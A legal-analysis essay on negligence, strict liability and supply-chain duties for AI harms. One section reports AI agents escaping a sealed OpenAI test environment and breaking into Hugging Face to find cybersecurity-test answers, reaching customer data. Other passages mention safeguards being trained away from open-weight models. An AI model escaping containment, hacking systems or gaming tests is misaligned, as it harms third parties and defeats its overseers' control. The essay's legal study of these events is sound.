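Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, doubts that many people who use AI, such as doctors and financial advisers, can see what might go wrong, even when they are careful. The argument so far has depended on careful people being able to do this.

Suppose a doctor is surprised when her hospital's software recommends sending a patient home. The hospital bought the software because it finds patterns that doctors miss, so she can't tell from her surprise whether it has made a mistake or found something important. If she overrules it whenever they disagree, it is useless, but if she follows it, she will sometimes follow its errors. Neither choice is clearly careless, so if the patient dies at home, the family may have no claim against her. Selbst fears that AI might reduce the total number of injuries while leaving the people it does injure without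 compensation.

Selbst identifies three other difficulties. People are bad at supervising machines, for example when the driver of a partly automated car must take over suddenly. AI brings new security weaknesses into decisions that people used to make without software. Its errors may also fall more heavily on some groups than others, which is hard for negligence law to address because it looks at one accident at a time. Courts normally learn what reasonable care means as a technology becomes familiar, but Selbst thinks company secrecy and the speed of change may prevent this. He wants legislatures to require AI systems that people can inspect and understand.

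The family could sue the developer instead, since it can measure how often its software is wrong across thousands of patients, whereas a doctor sees one recommendation at a time. Selbst worries that professionals could escape responsibility by buying a fancier computer if developers were liable in their place, but the doctor and the developer can both owe the patient a duty.

A developer might borrow Selbst's argument and say that it couldn't have foreseen its model's behaviour either. Abungu (2026) argues in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* that courts should not excuse a developer merely because an AI agent caused an injury by a new or complicated route. Under Abungu's approach, judges would use broad categories that favour injured people to decide whether a duty exists. They would then keep liability from spreading too far by examining the details when deciding breach and whether the harm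 was too remote. Choi agrees that the exact route matters little if the general kind of harm was foreseeable. On his view, a developer that releases a volatile system without proper controls can't use its volatility as an excuse. California has partly adopted this position by statute. Defendants there can no longer plead that an AI acted autonomously, though they can still dispute foreseeability.

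A court also does not need to understand a model's inner workings. Ramakrishnan points out that judges handle cases about careless employees by looking at training, supervision and accident rates, without any neuroscience. He would also let a jury infer carelessness from an obvious malfunction, such as a chatbot urging a user to kill himself, so the injured person would not need an expert to identify what the developer did wrong. This matters because many qualified experts have worked for AI companies or depend on them for access to models.

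This is a good answer for outrageous failures, but Selbst's hardest cases involve errors that look reasonable. Every diagnostic tool will produce some plausible diagnoses that turn out to be wrong, and these are not obvious malfunctions. *The Foreseeability Paradox* (2026) proposes that courts ask whether unpredictable behaviour could do serious harm in a particular use, and whether a person can override it. The doctor in the example could override the software, but she had difficulty knowing when to do so.

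### California's case against OpenAI

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment meant to be sealed and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's claim that about 700 AI agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. The agents gained access to five customer datasets.

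California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and makes several allegations about how OpenAI tested and monitored its models:

- It removed protections from experimental models that it knew to be dangerous, and tested them in a flawed environment.
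- It missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped.
- It learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.
- It broke its own internal policies while assuring the public that it had strict controls.

Bonta also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents.

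OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the state was singling the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Under *The T.J. Hooper*, the fact that other labs have the same problem would not excuse OpenAI from ordinary care, though it might help show that the problem is hard to solve. That fact would help OpenAI more under a professional standard.

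The allegations about monitoring are more serious than the one about removing protections. A developer can't measure how well a model hacks if the model refuses to try, so a careful developer may have to switch some protections off. It then needs a stronger test environment and someone to watch it. Responding to warnings takes little effort compared with the harm hundreds of hacking agents could do. No court has yet decided whether any of these allegations are true.

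In a negligence case, a claimant would try to prove foreseeable danger, missing precautions and ignored warnings. But instead of negligence, Bonta alleged public nuisance, which covers interference with rights the community shares, and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

Bonta probably had several reasons for not relying on negligence. Negligence requires an injury to the claimant, and nobody broke into California's own computers in the July attack. Damages would also do little for Bonta, because he mainly wants a court to make OpenAI change how it tests its models. A judge can order a company to end a public nuisance before it does more harm. The Unfair Competition Law also allows court orders, along with the return of money and penalties of $2,500 per violation. Like the states suing over ChatGPT, Bonta can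 also rely on OpenAI's public assurances.

Hugging Face could try suing OpenAI for negligence, since the ordinary duty of care can cover a company's internal tests. Product liability would probably not help, because OpenAI had not sold or distributed the experimental models. A negligence claim could still fail, because the cost of investigating a break-in may count as pure economic loss, which negligence law generally does not compensate. Ramakrishnan thinks courts might have to create a new duty for such cases, borrowing from the criminal law on hacking.

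Bonta's public nuisance claim has its own difficulties. Public nuisance began with things like blocked roads and polluted rivers, and OpenAI can argue that the security of other companies' computers is not a right that the public shares. Bonta will probably still have to address reasonable care, because California requires a public nuisance to be a substantial and unreasonable interference. Courts decide whether an interference is unreasonable by weighing its harm against the usefulness of the conduct.

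### Strict liability for the risk that remains

In the example of the $2 million safeguard, a careful developer still had a 0.4% yearly chance of causing a $500 million harm, which is an expected loss of $2 million a year. Under negligence, the victims bear the loss if the harm happens, because the developer took reasonable care.

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, thinks this is the wrong result for the most advanced AI. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares it to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Both can hurt people even when those responsible are careful, so the law applies strict liability to such "abnormally dangerous" activities. If AI developers had to pay for all the harm they caused, they would have a reason to ask whether a model was worth releasing at all, as well as how to release it carefully. In a July 2026 paper quoted by Ramakrishnan, Weil adds that some failures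 come from behaviour "that current science cannot predict or prevent". In those cases, a court could not name any reasonable precaution the developer had failed to take.

AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) discusses Weil's proposal to let people sue over disasters that were "nearly catastrophic", so that developers pay for the worst risks while there is still a company to sue. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, published a narrower model law. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* would make the developers of the most powerful models strictly liable, but only for catastrophic harm.

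Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model can itself be negligent. Pennsylvania's supreme court held in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to take. Lord Reid made the same point in a 1951 House of Lords case about cricket, saying that people shouldn't play on a ground if they can't do so without creating a substantial risk. A developer that said "we released it because we had no idea how to control it" would risk punitive damages. This answers Weil's claim that negligence can't deal with unpredictable models, but it doesn't help the victims of a model whose release was reasonable, for whom strict liability makes the most difference.

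Ramakrishnan's main objection is that strict liability would make developers pay for harms without letting them collect all the benefits. For example, the developer of a chatbot that answers questions about medicine doses earns little from each good answer, but might have to pay millions if somebody misused one. It would be tempted to make the chatbot refuse such questions. The woman who halved her insulin would find it easier to get compensation, but other people with diabetes might no longer get an answer. Weil would rather subsidise socially useful AI than weaken liability. But a general subsidy would not change the developer's decision about dose questions, because the developer would get the money whether or not the chatbot answered them.

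The rule also faces legal obstacles. Courts have usually applied it to people who carry out a dangerous activity, such as blasting, and not to those who sell them the equipment. The Third Restatement also excludes activities in common use, which may soon include advanced AI. Legislatures could override both limits, but they would have to decide which models count. An AI that can attack a power grid by itself seems abnormally dangerous, but the classification is less clear for one that finds software flaws, which defenders need as much as attackers do. The Future of Life Institute's proposal avoids some of this difficulty by focusing on the size of the harm, though developers are least likely to be able to pay for the damage when the harm is catastrophic.

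Weil's tiger comparison fits the Hugging Face incident better than it fits a chatbot on sale. OpenAI had custody of the models, no outside user had prompted them, and making OpenAI pay would not deprive the public of useful answers. But OpenAI was testing how dangerous its models were, and a company that had to pay for every escape might run fewer tests.

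## Which company in the AI supply chain owes the duty?

In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI trained the models, set the test and was responsible for monitoring it. An AI product on sale usually involves more companies. The chain runs from suppliers of data and computing power through the developer, the integrator and the deployer to the user. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, add the person who is affected but had no part in producing the effects, such as a job applicant whom the software rejects.

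| Company | What it usually knows | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Where the data came from | What a model learns from it |
| Cloud supplier | Who rents its computers | What its customers' models do |
| Developer | The model's known faults | How each customer uses the model |
| Integrator | How the product works | Faults the developer has not disclosed |
| Deployer | Who uses the product, and for what | How the other companies built and tested it |

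Assigning the duty is difficult mainly because the developer knows the model's faults, the deployer knows how it is used, and nobody knows both. Reed and colleagues give several reasons why warnings don't reach companies further down the chain. Companies withhold information for commercial reasons. A company may not know that it has created a risk, and some risks appear only when two companies' work is combined. Integrators are also often smaller and less technically capable than developers, although they adapt the model to the setting where it might hurt someone.

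Several companies can owe the same person a duty, so a court does not have to choose one. Dividing the damages is a separate problem. The companies mostly use contracts to divide liability among themselves, but a contract between two companies does not bind a stranger whom they injure. Colorado also has a rule about contracts that shift blame. A&O Shearman calls integrators the "squeezed middle" because an integrator that is liable to its customers may be unable to pass that liability back to the developer.

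The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks a duty to a stranger is harder to establish the further up the supply chain a company is. In its example, the integrator of a scan-reading tool may owe patients a duty if it should have known that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to spot. The developer of the underlying general model would probably not owe one for a use it could not foresee. Courts have long dealt with supply chains and have several more specific rules.

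### Suppliers of parts

In American product-liability law, section 5 of the Third Restatement's volume on products covers companies that make part of another company's product. The supplier is liable if the part itself was defective and the defect caused the harm. It is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the part into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm. Otherwise, responsibility stays with the company that put the product together.

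In 1996 a US federal appeals court applied this rule to DuPont, whose Teflon a company called Vitek had used in jaw implants. The implants broke up in patients' jaws, Vitek went bankrupt, and the patients sued DuPont. The court ruled for DuPont because Teflon was safe for many other uses and DuPont had not designed the implant. Two years later Congress gave suppliers of implant materials further protection, partly because it was concerned they would stop selling to implant makers.

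Like DuPont's Teflon, a general AI model has too many uses for its maker to study each one. But a model that tends to invent drug doses brings that fault into every health product built on it, and a court could well find the model itself defective. The developer would answer that no general model is reliable about doses and that integrators have to design around the problem. Developers are also often more involved in their customers' products than DuPont was. Many run the model on their own computers and can change it after the integrator's product goes on sale, and some help large customers adapt it.

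### Google and Character.AI

The component rule has already come up in an AI case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Sewell Setzer's mother alleged that Character.AI's two founders had developed a chatbot model, LaMDA, while working at Google. She also alleged that Google refused to release it, citing its safety and fairness policies, and that the founders left in 2021 to start Character.AI. Google later supplied Character.AI with cloud computing. In August 2024, Character.AI announced a $2.7 billion deal to license its model to Google, which rehired the founders.

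The alleged defect in the Character.AI app was that its model behaved too much like a person. Google argued that the app contained none of its technology. Judge Conway agreed that Google would not have supplied a component if Character.AI had merely used technology similar to what Google had made public. She compared this to a case in which a generic drug company had copied a brand-name company's label. But Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and that the app could not have existed without Google's specialised chips. Conway held that these allegations, if true, were enough to treat Google as a component manufacturer that had substantially participated in integrating its component into the app.

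Conway also let Garcia claim that Google had aided and abetted Character.AI. Aiding and abetting requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help. Google's internal research on the dangers of its own models could support the claim of knowledge. As for the help, Conway contrasted Google's tailored services with the services anybody could use on the social networks in a 2023 Supreme Court case about terrorism.

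A Google spokesperson told Law360 that the company "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it. The parties settled before a court could test either side's account. The ruling is least convincing on chips, because almost every AI product needs them and renting them out is very different from helping to design a chatbot's personality. Conway also relied on the allegations about technology and on the close relationship between the companies, so her decision probably poses little risk to an ordinary cloud supplier.

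### Warning the company in the middle

A supplier can sometimes meet its duty to warn by telling someone better placed to pass the warning on. For prescription drugs, that person is the doctor. In *Sterling Drug v. Cornish* (1966), chloroquine had damaged a patient's retinas, and a federal appeals court called her doctor a "learned intermediary" between her and the manufacturer. The company could have met its duty by warning doctors, who can weigh a drug's risks for a particular patient. It lost because it had not warned them adequately.

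California's supreme court set out a broader version, the sophisticated intermediary rule, in *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016). William Webb had developed mesothelioma, a cancer, after handling pipes made with asbestos. Special Electric had supplied asbestos to the pipe manufacturer, Johns-Manville. Under the rule, a supplier must either warn its customer adequately or know that the customer is aware, or should be aware, of the specific danger. The supplier must also actually and reasonably rely on the customer to warn people further down the supply chain. Special Electric lost the case. Jurors could conclude that Johns-Manville, although it knew a great deal about asbestos, did not know how dangerous Special Electric's type was.

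This rule suits a hospital. The developer tells the integrator that its model makes mistakes about doses for patients with kidney disease, the integrator tells the hospital, and a doctor checks the dose. The rule suits the council's chatbot much less well, because no doctor stands between the software and the woman with diabetes. A general notice that the model "may make mistakes" would probably not count as a warning of a specific danger. If the developer knows that its customer is three people with no medical experience, relying on them may not be reasonable.

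Even a good warning does not always end the developer's responsibility. If the developer could have made the model safer at little cost, a court may find that it should have done so. The rule also does not protect a developer that offers its own chatbot directly to the public.

### Changing the product

A manufacturer may escape liability if somebody substantially modified its product after the sale and the modification caused the harm. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a plastics company had cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine, and a 17-year-old employee injured his hand. New York's highest court held that the machine's manufacturer was not liable for a defect its customer had created, even if the change was foreseeable. The court softened this position in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), after another 17-year-old lost a hand in a supermarket's meat grinder. The supermarket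 had removed the guard, but the court held that the manufacturer might still have had a duty to warn about the danger of using the grinder without one.

Integrators often modify AI models by training them further on their own examples, which is called fine-tuning, or by giving them standing instructions about how to behave. Developers sell general models for this purpose, so a court should decide whether a change caused the injury before accepting it as a defence for the developer. If the integrator switched off a filter that would have blocked the insulin answer, the developer has a good defence. Fine-tuning the model on parking permits is irrelevant if it would have given the same answer anyway.

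### Work that an organisation can't hand over

Some deployers owe a duty that they can't pass to a supplier, which English courts call a non-delegable duty. An organisation with such a duty may hire someone else to do the work, but it is still liable if they do it carelessly. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a ten-year-old girl suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by an outside contractor. The UK Supreme Court held that the council owed her a non-delegable duty, because the school had taken charge of a vulnerable child and handed the contractor part of its own job of looking after her.

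Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) lists an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work and a hospital's duty to its patients as other examples. The Taskforce applies the rule to an NHS trust that buys an AI diagnostic tool. The trust can't escape liability by blaming a defect on the tool's maker, though it can ask the maker to contribute to the damages.

Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that the trust is likely to be liable even if it was not negligent in allowing the tool. That matters to patients because vicarious liability, the more familiar rule, doesn't apply to software. An employer is vicariously liable for an employee's carelessness, but an AI system is not a legal person, so it can't commit a wrong for which someone else is liable.

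The Taskforce may have gone further than existing cases support. In *Woodland*, the claim depended on the contractor's carelessness, but an AI tool can make a mistake when nobody was careless. The House of Lords also held in *Davie v New Merton Board Mills* (1959) that an employer was not liable for a hidden defect in a tool it had bought from a reputable supplier. Parliament changed that rule for employees in 1969, but not for patients. A judge would therefore have to decide whether diagnostic software is more like a contractor or a purchased tool. The comparison with a contractor seems stronger if the software reads the scan by itself than if it only highlights areas for a radiologist to examine.

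### *Begum v Maran*

Under English law, a person is not normally liable for harm that others do, so a company far up the supply chain is generally not liable for harm done by someone further down. One exception applies to a defendant who created the source of the danger.

In *Hamida Begum (on behalf of MD Khalil Mollah) v Maran (UK) Ltd* (2021), the Court of Appeal of England and Wales considered how far that exception might go. Maran, a shipbroker in England, arranged the sale of an old oil tanker for scrap. The buyer sold it to a yard in Bangladesh, where workers took tankers apart by hand on tidal mud, without cranes, scaffolding or harnesses. Mohammed Khalil Mollah fell from the ship and died. His widow sued Maran, which had never owned the ship or controlled the yard.

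Her case depended on what Maran knew. The buyer paid over $16 million, a high price for scrap, and the ship had little fuel left. Both facts suggested the ship was going to Bangladesh, and for the appeal Maran accepted that it had known this. The only safe yards large enough were in China, but they cost more.

Her first argument for a duty compared the tanker to the ginger beer in Mrs Donoghue's case. Norton Rose Fulbright (2021) explains that the judges had doubts about this comparison because the snail was in the bottle when it left the factory, whereas the danger to Mollah came mainly from how other people demolished the ship. Her second argument was that Maran had created the danger by sending the ship to that yard. The judges called this an "unusual extension" of earlier cases but let both arguments go forward. They decided only that her claim was not bound to fail, so the case does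 not establish that Maran owed Mollah a duty.

The sale contract required the buyer to choose a yard with good safety practices, but the evidence suggested that everyone involved expected the buyer to ignore this. Lord Justice Coulson thought Maran could have made payment depend on delivery to a safe yard. AI developers have similar clauses in their terms of use. A developer is in much the same position as Maran if it bans medical uses but keeps taking money from a customer it knows is selling its model as a doctor.

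A developer with thousands of customers usually knows little about each one. The Taskforce concludes that someone who develops or deploys AI is unlikely to be liable for a bad actor's misuse unless the AI was "obviously dangerous" or they had the power to prevent the misuse and should have used it. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the Taskforce's view that the more general the AI's purpose, "the more extreme the circumstances would have to be" for liability to arise. The Taskforce compares a general model to a kitchen knife. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison because misusing an AI model could do far more widespread damage than misusing a knife.

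A more recent decision helps companies that merely fail to supervise others. In *Sintes v Tower Hamlets* (2026), a woman had an accident involving poles left on a London street. The trial judge held the council responsible for failing to inspect the street and remove the poles. According to Deka Chambers' *The Dekagram* (2026), the Court of Appeal said he should have asked what would have happened if the council "had done nothing at all". Farrar's Building's *Joshua Hedgman succeeds in the Court of Appeal* reports that the council had licensed the market traders who created the danger but owed no duty over it. A developer could cite *Sintes* against a complaint that it failed to police its customers. The case would be less useful against a complaint about the model itself, because the model would not exist if the developer had done nothing.

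### How the EU AI Act divides the work

The EU AI Act assigns most of its duties by role, so a regulator need not start by working out who was at fault. The main role is provider, which, under the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25*, includes an organisation that has someone else develop a system and then puts it into service under its own name.

The role can also move. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 25*, another company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it:

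- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market (though a contract can allocate the duties differently);
- makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk;
- changes the purpose of another system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that particular system but must help the new provider. Since the July 2026 amendments, this help expressly includes technical documentation, access for testing, and information about "known limitations and failure modes". Such information tends to stay with companies at the top of the supply chain. But the original provider doesn't owe this help if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one, so a developer that doesn't want to share its test results may include that statement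 to avoid the duty.

Under a separate rule, the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a model, tool or component for it must agree in writing on information and technical access. The European Commission's AI Office may publish template terms, but companies don't have to use them. A small integrator may have to accept whatever terms the developer offers.

In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2026) tests these rules on realistic cases. In one, a retailer buys software that ranks applicants for shop jobs, then also uses it to decide on promotions, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. These changes probably amount to a substantial modification. It is less clear whether only retraining the software on the past year's applications, or lowering the score an applicant needs to reach the shortlist, would also count.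 The answer depends largely on which changes the original provider anticipated in its conformity assessment.

His hospital example is more troubling. One company's software scores patients' risk before surgery, and another company's software uses the score to set how readily it raises an alarm after surgery. The first company makes an update that it had planned and declared in advance, and the scores become more accurate for elderly patients. But the alarm software was tested on the old scores, so it may now miss patients who are getting worse. Neither company has made a substantial modification, and each product passed its own assessment.

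Developers of general models have duties to integrators whether or not the final product is high-risk. According to European Commission guidelines (2025), they must keep documentation of the model's capabilities and limitations because integrators need it to build their products and meet their own obligations. Reed and colleagues point out that this information is necessarily generic. A developer can describe known biases in its training data, but it can't predict how they will affect a particular bank's customers.

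An integrator that fine-tunes a model rarely takes over these duties. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) discusses the Commission's test, under which a modifier becomes the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, that would be over 3 × 10²⁴, far more than most integrators would use. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* notes that even then, the modifier's duties cover only its modification.

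None of this makes a developer liable to an injured person, but the documents could matter in a negligence case. An integrator that received a list of the model's failures can hardly claim it didn't know about them, and a developer that sent one has a better argument that it relied on the integrator to act.

### Due diligence on other companies

The EU's corporate sustainability due diligence directive, by contrast, requires a very large company to look for human-rights and environmental harm across its "chain of activities", including harm by its business partners. When lawmakers were still negotiating the directive, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre hoped in *Taming the monster* that it would impose a duty of care on technology companies for their full value chain, including the effects of their products.

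The final directive fell short of that, and the EU has since weakened it. The original version, in force from July 2024, included an EU-wide rule on civil liability, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre credits with strengthening victims' right to a remedy. Amendments published in February 2026 removed that rule and left liability to national law. They also limited the directive to companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, according to National Law Review's *Corporate Reporting and Due Diligence Entering a New Era in the EU* (2026). For companies from outside the EU, only EU turnover counts. Latham & Watkins' *EU Sustainability Omnibus Published in the Official Journal* (2026) explains that member states have until 26 July 2028 to put the changes into national law.

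The directive mostly covers a company's suppliers. It also covers some distribution, transport and storage of the company's products, but not what customers do with them. An AI developer large enough to qualify might have to investigate how a contractor treats the people who label its training data, but it would not have to investigate whether an integrator's chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. Most integrators are too small to have duties under the directive themselves.

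### Open-weight models

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine its behaviour. Anyone can then download the model, run it on their own computers and change it. The developer can't monitor these copies or recall them if it discovers a fault.

This lack of control could reduce the developer's legal exposure. In *Tulip Trading v Bitcoin Association* (2023), the Court of Appeal found it arguable that the developers of open-source cryptocurrency software owed duties to the currency's owners, because they controlled the software by updating it. The Taskforce cites the case to support its view that an integrator is more likely to have assumed a duty if it has issued updates to deal with risks. On that reasoning, a developer that publishes a model and never updates it looks less likely to owe a duty than one that keeps fixing it. A&O Shearman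 thinks few companies would respond by withholding updates, because doing so could make an injury more likely and might itself be a breach if a court found a duty anyway.

The developer does control the decision to release a model, and a duty of care could apply to that decision. A company that knows it can't recall a product has more reason to test it first. Conway's remark in *Garcia* about publicly available technology would not necessarily protect the developer. She was discussing an app that might have used technology similar to Google's, whereas an integrator that downloads a model's weights puts the developer's actual model into its product.

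Misuse is a harder problem because somebody who downloads a model can often train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The developer could rely on *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* and blame the person who removed the safeguards, but that person may be anonymous or have no money. A claimant would reply that the developer knew this would happen because it had happened to earlier models. Under the Taskforce's approach, that argument would probably succeed only if the model was obviously dangerous without its safeguards.

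The AI Act also handles open models awkwardly. Someone who removes a model's safeguards does not become the provider of a new model, because the work takes far less computing power than the threshold of a third of what was used to train the original. Developers of open-source models do not have to document them for integrators unless the models pose systemic risk. Open-source suppliers are also exempt from needing written agreements with integrators, but not when they supply general-purpose models. An integrator that downloads a free general-purpose model for a high-risk product therefore needs a written agreement with a developer that may not know the integrator exists.

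### Agents that use several companies' services

An AI agent pursues a goal by taking actions, often without a person approving each one. Reed and colleagues explain that the user sets the goal but the agent chooses the means, which may include recruiting other agents. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes a website where agents also hire people for errands. One agent advertised for someone to bring a cold Pepsi and meet a man outside a club in Barcelona.

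Suppose a landlord tells an AI agent to get a boiler repaired by Friday. The agent contacts another company's booking agent, which mistakes an expired safety certificate for a valid one and sends an unqualified repairer. A third company's payment service releases the money. The repairer makes the boiler worse, and carbon monoxide poisons the tenant.

Existing rules partly settle who owes the duty. The landlord and the repairer owe the tenant a duty whatever software they used. The booking company probably does too, because it chose the repairer and a bodily injury was a foreseeable result of choosing badly. The company behind the landlord's agent has a better defence if it had good reason to trust the certificate check. The payment company did nothing to make the boiler more dangerous. The developers of the two agents' models are further removed from the injury, but either might owe a duty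 if its model tended to misread dates and the developer knew that people used the model to check certificates.

This assumes that the tenant can find out which agent did what. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that technical standards can establish that an agent exists and has permission to use a service, but not who is legally responsible for it. To close this "legal attribution gap", the paper proposes a registry that would tie each agent to an identified person or company. The tenant would then know whom to sue, but a court would still have to decide whether the defendant owed her a duty.

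Two cases suggest that automating a decision does not remove responsibility for it, though neither was about negligence. Reed and colleagues describe how the Dutch tax authority's scoring system marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters. The data-protection regulator rejected the authority's argument that no human had decided to discriminate. In the United States, a federal judge in 2024 let a job applicant, Derek Mobley, pursue a claim that the software company Workday had acted as the agent of employers that used its screening tools.

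The Taskforce similarly considers it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm from an AI acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. But it accepts that courts may struggle with the most autonomous systems unless the law develops. Reed and colleagues would keep the organisation using the AI primarily responsible to regulators, and make other companies responsible according to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm.

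Schnurr explains that Article 25 of the AI Act fits AI agents poorly. Under the article, a company becomes a provider when it changes a system's purpose to a high-risk one. But an AI office assistant might start ranking job applicants as a step towards some other goal, without anyone having decided to change its purpose.

### Who owes what over the council's chatbot

If the council is in England, the integrator is the company most likely to owe a duty to the woman who halved her insulin. The integrator designed the chatbot for the public, could test how the chatbot answered medical questions, and could have made it refuse to answer them.

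Her claim against the developer depends on how a court reads the old cases. On the Taskforce's approach, a court might say that the developer could not foresee that a council's housing chatbot would give advice about insulin, and that the integrator had a chance to examine the model before deploying it, while Mrs Donoghue's café could not see into the opaque bottle. On a broader reading, the developer only had to foresee that people would ask chatbots about medicine, as they often do. An integrator also can't check every answer a model might give, so some dangers are as well hidden as the snail. The broader reading seems right if the unmodified model would have given the same advice, but not if the integrator had removed a safeguard.

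She has a good argument that offering the chatbot was the council's own act, and that the council had to take reasonable care in choosing and checking it. The council might compare itself to Tower Hamlets and say that it merely failed to catch a supplier's mistake, but if it had done nothing, the chatbot would not have been there to answer her. She is unlikely to show that the council's duty was non-delegable, because residents who visit a website are not in the council's care in the way that pupils or patients are.

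The Taskforce's view also suggests that the housing claimant has a stronger case against the council than against the other companies. It expects courts to treat a chatbot's statement as coming from the organisation whose authority the chatbot appears to have, and thinks developers and integrators are unlikely to count as making the statement. The council could then try to recover its loss from the integrator under their contract.

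If the council is in an EU country, the AI Act places most of the duties on the integrator, as long as the integrator is the provider. But the chatbot carries the council's name, and if the council commissioned it and put it into service under that name, the council may have been the provider from the start. If the council instead bought a finished chatbot that evaluates eligibility for benefits, the chatbot is high-risk, and the council takes over the provider's duties by putting its name on it, including the conformity assessment, unless the contract leaves them with the integrator. A finished chatbot that doesn't evaluate eligibility isn't high-risk, and adding the council's name to it doesn't transfer those duties.

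## How are causation and shared blame settled when several companies were involved?

Suppose a court finds that the developer, the integrator and the council all owed a duty of care to the woman with diabetes, and that all three were careless. She still has to prove that their carelessness caused her illness. If she does, the court has to decide how much each should pay.

### The but-for test and the scope of liability

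A court normally asks whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's breach. In *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital* (1969), a night watchman in London went to hospital after drinking tea that contained arsenic, and the doctor on duty sent him away without examining him. He died a few hours later. The hospital was careless, but his widow lost because he would probably have died before anyone could identify the poison and give him the antidote. A claimant must show that the breach more likely than not caused the harm.

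Courts also limit liability to the kinds of harm that made the defendant's conduct careless. Lord Hoffmann, an English judge, gave the example in 1996 of a doctor who carelessly tells a mountaineer that his knee is sound. The mountaineer goes on an expedition he would otherwise have skipped and gets hurt in a way that has nothing to do with his knee. Although the doctor's advice is a but-for cause of the injury, the doctor isn't liable.

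To apply this limit to a chatbot, a court has to know how the integrator was careless. If it only let the housing information go out of date, the insulin answer is outside the scope of that breach. If it never tested the chatbot on medical questions, the insulin answer is within the scope, because testing should have caught it.

### When nobody can reproduce the answer

A chatbot usually picks its words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. The answer also depends on the earlier conversation, the integrator's standing instructions and any documents the software looked up. By the time of a trial, the developer may have replaced the model. Narayanan and Potkewitz (2024), in *A risk-based approach to assessing liability risk for AI-driven harms*, add that so many components and so much data go into an AI system that the root cause of a fault can be difficult to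 find.

A saved transcript proves what the chatbot told the woman, but applying the but-for test also requires knowing what the chatbot would have told her if the companies had been careful.

If the old model still exists, experts can estimate this by running her conversation many times. Suppose the chatbot gives the dangerous answer in 30 of 1,000 runs without a filter that the integrator should have installed, and in only 3 of 1,000 with it. The filter would have prevented about 27 of every 30 dangerous answers, so it would have had roughly a 90% chance of protecting her. She passes the but-for test, assuming she would have taken her usual dose if the chatbot had not told her to halve it.

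Now suppose the best available filter would only have cut the number from 30 to 20. There is a one in three chance that it would have protected her, so she loses. Everyone else the chatbot injured in this way also loses, even though the filter would have spared a third of them. English and American judges have faced the same problem in cases about toxic chemicals, where they often ask whether the defendant more than doubled the risk.

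The user's prompts complicate the test further. A developer might argue that a user who rephrased a forbidden question ten times would have got round a better filter too. That argument could defeat his claim on causation, but it does not work against the woman, who only mentioned her blood sugar. Her prompt and the missing filter were both but-for causes of the answer, and the law does not require a breach to be the only cause.

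It may be hard to tell from a user's prompt what an AI agent went on to do. Mukherjee and Chang imagine a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. They propose that courts draw a graph connecting the people, companies and AI systems involved, and use it to trace responsibility back to human choices. The graph could help a judge organise the evidence, but it can't show what the agents would have done under better safeguards unless somebody can test them.

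### Exceptions to the but-for test

The but-for test gives a strange result when two causes would each have been enough to produce the harm. In a Minnesota case from 1920, a fire started by a railway engine merged with another fire and burned a man's property. Either fire might have destroyed the property alone, so the railway could argue that its fire made no difference. The court held that the railway could still be liable, and the Third Restatement treats each sufficient cause as a cause of the harm.

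Safeguards can fail in a similar way. Suppose the developer's model should have flagged dangerous conversations and the integrator should have had staff watching for flags, but neither happened. The developer can argue that nobody would have read its flag, and the integrator can argue that there was no flag to read. In 1928, an Alabama court accepted this kind of argument from a company that had hired out a car with bad brakes, because the driver might never have tried to use them. But if both companies could use the argument, each would escape liability because the other was also careless. Treating the two failures together as sufficient causes avoids this.

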